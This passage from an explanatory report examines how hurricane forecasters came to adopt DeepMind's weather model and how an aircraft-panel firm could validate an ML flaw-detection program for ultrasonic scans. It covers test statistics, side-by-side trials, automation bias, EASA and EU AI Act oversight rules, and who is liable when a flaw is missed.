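It isn't clear how much of the gap the wish for steadiness explains. Cangialosi and colleagues show that the official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were steadier than those of five leading models and methods between 2023 and 2025, but they don't include DeepMind's model in that comparison. Researchers could test the explanation by smoothing the DeepMind model's forecasts until they changed as little as the official ones, then comparing the errors. If the smoothed forecasts were still more accurate, the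 wish for steadiness couldn't explain the whole gap.

Forecasters may also overrate their own product. Hogsett says that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any individual model. That was true of Atlantic track forecasts over 2023 to 2025 in a comparison that did not include DeepMind's model, but it was not true of the 2025 season when that model was included. Hogsett was also urging the public to follow one official source, which is sensible advice during an emergency even if a model is sometimes more accurate.

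The track scores alone therefore can't establish aversion. A better test would measure how far forecasters shifted their forecasts towards DeepMind's model and towards a conventional model with an equally good record. If they consistently shifted less towards DeepMind's, without a reason such as late delivery or larger jumps, that would suggest aversion to the new kind of model.

### Whether checking led to adoption

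The Center tested the AI models, found that they were good and started using them. Quick, public checking may have overcome any aversion, but this is one organisation, and nobody knows what its forecasters would have done without the scores.

The Center's forecasters had other reasons to adopt DeepMind's model. Several of the Center's staff helped to develop it, and Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists Hogsett, Cangialosi and Martinez as co-authors on the paper describing it. People may be more willing to use a tool that they or their colleagues helped to build, as the allocators at Tapestry seem to have been. The main American conventional model also had its worst hurricane season in more than two decades in 2025, which would have made any good alternative more attractive. The Center also had a long-established routine for trying out new models.

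Separating these influences would require a comparison group. The Center couldn't reasonably hide a model's scores from some of its forecasters during a real hurricane, but it could run an experiment with past storms during training. All the forecasters would see the same model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half would also see how its earlier predictions had turned out. If checking increases adoption, that half should move their own forecasts closer to the model's when the model is accurate. The experiment should also include forecasts with a poor record, such as the European AI model's wind forecasts from 2025, to test whether the scores help forecasters choose between models or make them more willing to follow any model.

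## Introducing a machine-learning tool in safety-critical engineering

A flaw inside an aircraft panel, unlike a hurricane's path, stays hidden unless a better test reveals it or the panel fails. An engineering firm therefore has to build a record of a machine's accuracy deliberately.

Suppose a firm makes carbon-fibre panels for aircraft wings. A robot moves an ultrasound probe over each panel. Gaps between the layers of fibre reflect some of the sound, and software turns the echoes into images that an inspector searches for flaws. The firm is considering a machine-learning program that divides each scan into sections and labels each one "flaw" or "no flaw".

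The program could save inspectors a lot of time. *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) reports that scanning the wing covers of a midsize airliner takes about 40 minutes and reading the scans takes about as long again. Any flaws can add an hour or more. But a missed flaw could weaken a wing, so inspectors have good reason to want evidence that the program works before they rely on it.

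### Testing the program on the firm's own panels

The supplier may have measured the program's accuracy on panels with a different thickness, shape or resin. The firm should therefore test the program on scans of its own panels that were not used to train or adjust it. The firm should hold back whole panels, because neighbouring sections of a panel look alike, and a program trained on some sections will do unusually well on the others.

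The firm also has to know which sections are flawed. It can build panels with artificial flaws in known places, or scan ordinary panels and then cut them up. Its inspectors should read the same scans without knowing the answers. Suppose the test includes 200 flawed sections:

| | Inspectors found the flaw | Inspectors missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Program found the flaw** | 170 | 20 |
| **Program missed it** | 6 | 4 |

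The program found 190 of the flaws (95%) and the inspectors found 176 (88%). The comparison depends on the 26 flaws that only one of them found, 20 by the program and 6 by the inspectors. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

The firm should also count false alarms on sound sections and examine the six flaws that only the inspectors found. If all six were near the edge of a panel, the program is probably worse at finding flaws there.

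### How many trials the firm needs

Inspection engineers often want to show that a method detects at least 90% of flaws of a given size, with 95% confidence. By convention, a method passes if it detects 29 out of 29 such flaws. If its true detection rate were only 90%, the chance of detecting all 29 would be

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

This is just under 5%. With 28 flaws the chance would be 5.2%, which is slightly too high. A firm that wants to allow for one miss has to plan a larger test from the start, in which the method must detect at least 45 of 46 flaws.

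A method that passes could still miss nearly one flaw in ten. The test also fails many good methods, since a program that detects 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of finding all 29. If a supplier adjusts a failed program and tries again, a later pass is weaker evidence, because a program that detects exactly 90% of flaws has about a 5% chance of passing each time but a 38% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

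A similar calculation gives a limit on any error rate after a run of trials without errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
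|---|---|
| 29 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

A trial counts only if the program could have made the error being measured. To show that the program misses no more than 1% of flaws, the firm needs 300 flawed sections, however many sound ones it has scanned. If 2% of sections are flawed, it would have to scan and verify about 15,000 sections from ordinary production to find that many. The trials also have to be independent. The firm learns much less from a hundred flaws that one technician made in one panel on the same afternoon than from a hundred in different panels and batches.

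### When caution is reasonable

An inspector who remains cautious after 300 trials without a miss may be right, because the program could still miss 1% of flaws. That may be far too many if a missed flaw could bring down an aircraft. But the firm has to apply the same standard to its inspectors, who missed 12% in the example. Doubt about the program is a better reason to add another check than to go back to relying on the inspectors alone.

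Changed conditions are a better reason for caution, because the limit of 3/*n* applies only to scans like those in the test. A new resin, a worn probe or a different panel shape could make the program worse without any warning. In experiments by Tunukovic and colleagues, one of three AI models missed a flaw that looked smaller than it was because neighbouring passes of the probe didn't overlap enough there.

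Tunukovic and colleagues expect trained inspectors to cope better with unfamiliar scans, because they understand the physics and don't rely only on patterns they have seen before. They didn't test this. Still, an inspector who objects that "it has never seen this resin" gives the firm a claim it can test, unlike someone who just dislikes the program.

### Running the program beside the inspectors

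If the program does well on the test panels, the firm can run it on everyday production without showing anyone its output. The inspectors work as before, so a bad program can't do harm. The firm learns how well the program performs on dirty surfaces and poor scans, and how often its results differ from the inspectors'. The firm also measures how well the inspectors work unaided, which it will need to know later.

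When the firm starts showing inspectors the program's verdicts, they should record their own verdict on each panel before seeing the program's. Otherwise the firm can't tell whether an inspector who agrees with the program saw the same echo or just accepted what was on the screen. With both judgements on record, it can count how often inspectors change their minds and how often they are right to. However, inspectors may take longer and may become attached to their first answer. Once the firm has enough data, it could require a first judgement on only a random share of panels.

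### Checking agreements as well as disagreements

The firm next needs to find out who was right. For this it could use a slower and more sensitive scan, such as X-ray tomography, which builds a three-dimensional image of the inside of a part. Suppose that in one year it inspects 10,000 sections. It checks every section that the program or an inspector flagged, and a random 300 of those that neither flagged:

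| Who flagged the section | Sections | Checked | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 150 | 150 | 140 |
| Program only | 200 | 200 | 22 |
| Inspector only | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| Neither | 9,600 | 300 | 0 |

The firm knows of 172 flaws. The program found 162 of them (94%) and the inspectors found 150 (87%). These percentages could be much too high. No flaws were found in 300 sections, but up to about 1% of the 9,600 could still be flawed. If 1% were, there would be 96 more flaws, and the program would have found only 60% of the total and the inspectors 56%.

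The firm can show that the program finds more flaws than the inspectors by checking only the sections where the two disagree, because both missed any flaw in the last row. To find out how safe the inspection is, the firm has to check more of the sections that both passed, which the selective inspector in the earlier example never did. If it checked 3,000 of these instead of 300 and found no flaws, it would expect to have missed at most about 10.

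Inspectors should record their reason for each override before the result of the check arrives, as in the example of the 400 disputed welds. Useful categories for ultrasonic scans might be a known repair, a poor scan, or a different reading of the same echo.

Inspectors should also record a reason when they abandon their own judgement for the program's. If only overrides require paperwork, a tired inspector will find it easier to agree. The firm might then mistake the drop in overrides for growing trust in the program.

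### Three levels of automation at Strathclyde

Tunukovic and colleagues, most of them at the University of Strathclyde, compared three ways of dividing this work. They scanned two carbon-fibre samples shaped like real aircraft parts. The manufacturer, Spirit AeroSystems, had made the samples with 36 artificial flaws, mostly small pieces of plastic between the layers.

The researchers used three AI models. One searched a top-down view of the sample for flaws. Another flagged side-view slices that looked unlike flawless material. The third analysed the whole scan in three dimensions, which took several minutes.

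| Level | What the inspector does | Results for the 36 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | Reviews the whole scan with the models' suggestions | Top-view model found 36, with 4 false alarms; side-view model found 33, with 7 |
| Partial automation | Reviews only the areas where these two models disagree | The models agreed on 33 flaws, leaving 3 flaws and 11 false alarms to review |
| High automation | Supervises while the three-dimensional model settles disagreements | Models found 36, with no false alarms |

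At the highest level, the models took 94 seconds for one sample and 57 for the other. Tunukovic and colleagues compare this with 40 minutes for an inspector reading a part about twice the size. The time saving is probably real, but the comparison is rough because no inspector read these samples. For the same reason, nobody tested whether a person would correctly settle the 14 disagreements at the middle level.

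Combining the models removed false alarms but couldn't find any more flaws, since the top-view model had already found all 36. Even if these were 36 independent trials, they would show only that the detection rate was at least 92%, with 95% confidence. Natural flaws may also be harder to detect than pieces of plastic with a known size and shape. The researchers plan to test other types of flaw, such as porosity (tiny bubbles in the material).

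Having the inspector review only the models' disagreements is risky if the models share a weakness. The top-view and side-view models learned from different data, but both relied on the same automatic step to remove the echo from the far side of the sample. That step can also remove part of the signal from a flaw close to that side. If both models missed such a flaw, they would agree that the area was sound, and at the two higher levels nobody would be asked to look at it.

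### Deciding who reads which scans

The firm can use its own year of results to compare the options:

| Who reads the scans | Known flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors alone | 150 | 50 |
| Program alone | 162 | 188 |
| Both, with a further check if either flags a section | 172 | 228 |

Replacing the inspectors with the program would find 12 more flaws and cause 138 more false alarms, or about 12 needless checks for each extra flaw. Keeping the inspectors as well would find another 10 flaws. For aircraft panels, using the program and keeping the inspectors are probably both worthwhile, for the same reason as any other check.

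But the inspectors may not have to read everything. Suppose nine of the ten flaws that only they found were near places where a panel changes thickness, and these areas make up 15% of all sections. The inspectors could read those 1,500 sections and leave the other 8,500 to the program, and the firm would expect to miss only one known flaw in 10,000 sections. Ten flaws are too few to confirm this pattern, so the firm should first test it on the next year's results.

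A reasonable division might therefore be:

- The program alone reads plain sections of a kind on which it has a long record, and the firm checks a random sample of its all-clears.
- Inspectors and the program both read the areas where each finds flaws that the other misses.
- Inspectors alone read panels made from a new material, until the firm has repeated its tests. The program can run silently on these panels in the meantime.

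When the expert and the tool both read a section, they see the same scan, as in the chest X-ray experiment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Checking the section with a different kind of scan avoids this problem.

### What regulators require and propose

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) hasn't finished its rules for AI. Its first proposal, published in November 2025, contains general standards for systems that assist or cooperate with people. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public could comment until March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. Maintenance could be one of them, as EASA slides list finding damage in images as a possible use of AI there.

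In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes tools by how much people depend on them. A tool may not need formal approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work, the tool should meet requirements that match the risk. Under this approach, the panel firm's program might need little approval while inspectors still read every scan themselves, but much more once it began clearing sections alone.

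The same paper warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that putting a human "in the loop" alone isn't enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human's role is realistic, and how they will notice if the system's performance falls or its data change. The firm's random checks would help answer the second question.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. The developer has to supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can, as appropriate:

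- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

The article mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. It protects an inspector's power to override the program but doesn't require anyone to check whether the overrides were right. A firm could comply even if its inspectors rejected most of the program's correct warnings.

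Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for giving developers the duty to make people aware of automation bias. They argue that this doesn't adequately address a system's design and the setting in which people use it, both of which can cause the bias. In the panel firm, for example, the supplier could display a warning on every screen, but only the firm can decide how many panels an inspector has to read in a shift.

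These requirements don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 and to certain other uses, such as employment and education, from 2 December 2027. Lawmakers postponed both dates partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and only one of the standards for high-risk AI had been published by October 2026. In aviation, the requirements will come through EASA's own rules, which it is proposing in response to this part of the Act.

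It is also unclear which inspection programs count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that a "safety component" can include AI that detects when a safety-related part is worn and may need replacing. A program built into a pressure vessel to monitor its welds could therefore count as high-risk if the vessel also needs an independent assessment before sale. A program that reads scans in the factory and never becomes part of the vessel is harder to classify. The guidelines won't settle such questions for good because, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out, even the final version will not be binding.

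The US aviation and nuclear regulators' main documents on AI are plans. The Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes AI that stays fixed once in service from AI that keeps learning, and recommends introducing AI step by step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of AI use, from giving people information to running equipment without them, and mostly covers preparing the agency to review such uses. Neither document sets a pass mark for a program that reads scans. However, the nuclear regulator already requires ultrasonic inspectors and their procedures to pass tests on samples with known flaws, and a firm could reasonably expect the same of a program.

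### When the program works well

When a program rarely makes mistakes, inspectors stop expecting them. In the firm's results, the program cleared 9,650 sections and missed 10 known flaws. An inspector who reviewed 100 cleared sections a day would encounter one of those flaws about every two weeks. After a month of finding almost nothing, few people would search the next scan as carefully as the first. Bertović's trainees faced far more frequent errors, and every trainee still accepted at least one error.

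People who rely on a machine can also lose the skill they would need to notice its mistakes. Tunukovic and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Endsley and Kiris, in which people who had relied on automation did worse at doing the task by hand than people who had worked without it. They also cite a 1996 suggestion that people occasionally take over from the machine. Neither shows how fast an experienced ultrasonic inspector would lose skill, or how much practice would prevent it.

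The firm could have inspectors read a random 10% of panels without the program. This would give them practice but test their skill poorly, because 1,000 sections would contain only about 17 known flaws. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in their detection rate from 88% to 78%, the firm would need about 220 flawed sections from before the change and 220 from after it.

The firm could mix old scans with known flaws into the inspectors' daily work. Airport security does something similar by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The inspectors would see flaws more often, which should help keep them alert, and the firm would find out quickly if they began to miss more. It would have to tell them in advance and make sure that nobody rejected a real panel because of an old scan.

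These measures take time, which reduces the saving that made the program attractive. A firm that leaves them out of its budget will overestimate what the program is worth. It will also have no one who can take over if an update makes the program worse.

### Who is liable

*Human-in-the-Loop* holds that the human has ultimate responsibility when AI supports an inspection. Many of the people concerned are uneasy about this. In an EASA survey, aviation professionals named liability as one of the risks, and about two-thirds had reservations about AI, according to Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI*.

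Legal liability depends on the country and on who is claiming. If a flawed panel injures a passenger, the manufacturer may be liable for selling a defective product, whether its inspector followed the program or overrode it. The program's developer may be liable too. The EU's revised product liability directive counts software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

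A claim that the inspector was negligent would depend on what a competent inspector would have done with the same information. Overriding the program isn't automatically negligent, and following it isn't automatically a defence, especially if the inspector knew the scan was poor. Employers usually have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work, but an inspector could still lose their job or professional certificate.

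An inspector is also easier to blame for clearing a flawed section that the program flagged, because the log contains the ignored warning. If both missed the flaw, the inspector can point to the program's all-clear. An inspector who thinks about this will accept too many of the program's warnings and question too few of its all-clears. The second habit is the dangerous one because it can leave flaws undetected.

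The firm can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance what inspectors should do when they disagree with the program. For example, it could require a further scan before anyone clears a section that either the inspector or the program has flagged, so that no inspector has to dismiss a warning on their own authority. The firm should also state in writing that it won't punish inspectors for honest mistakes made while following the procedure, including when they flag a section that the program cleared and the further scan finds nothing.
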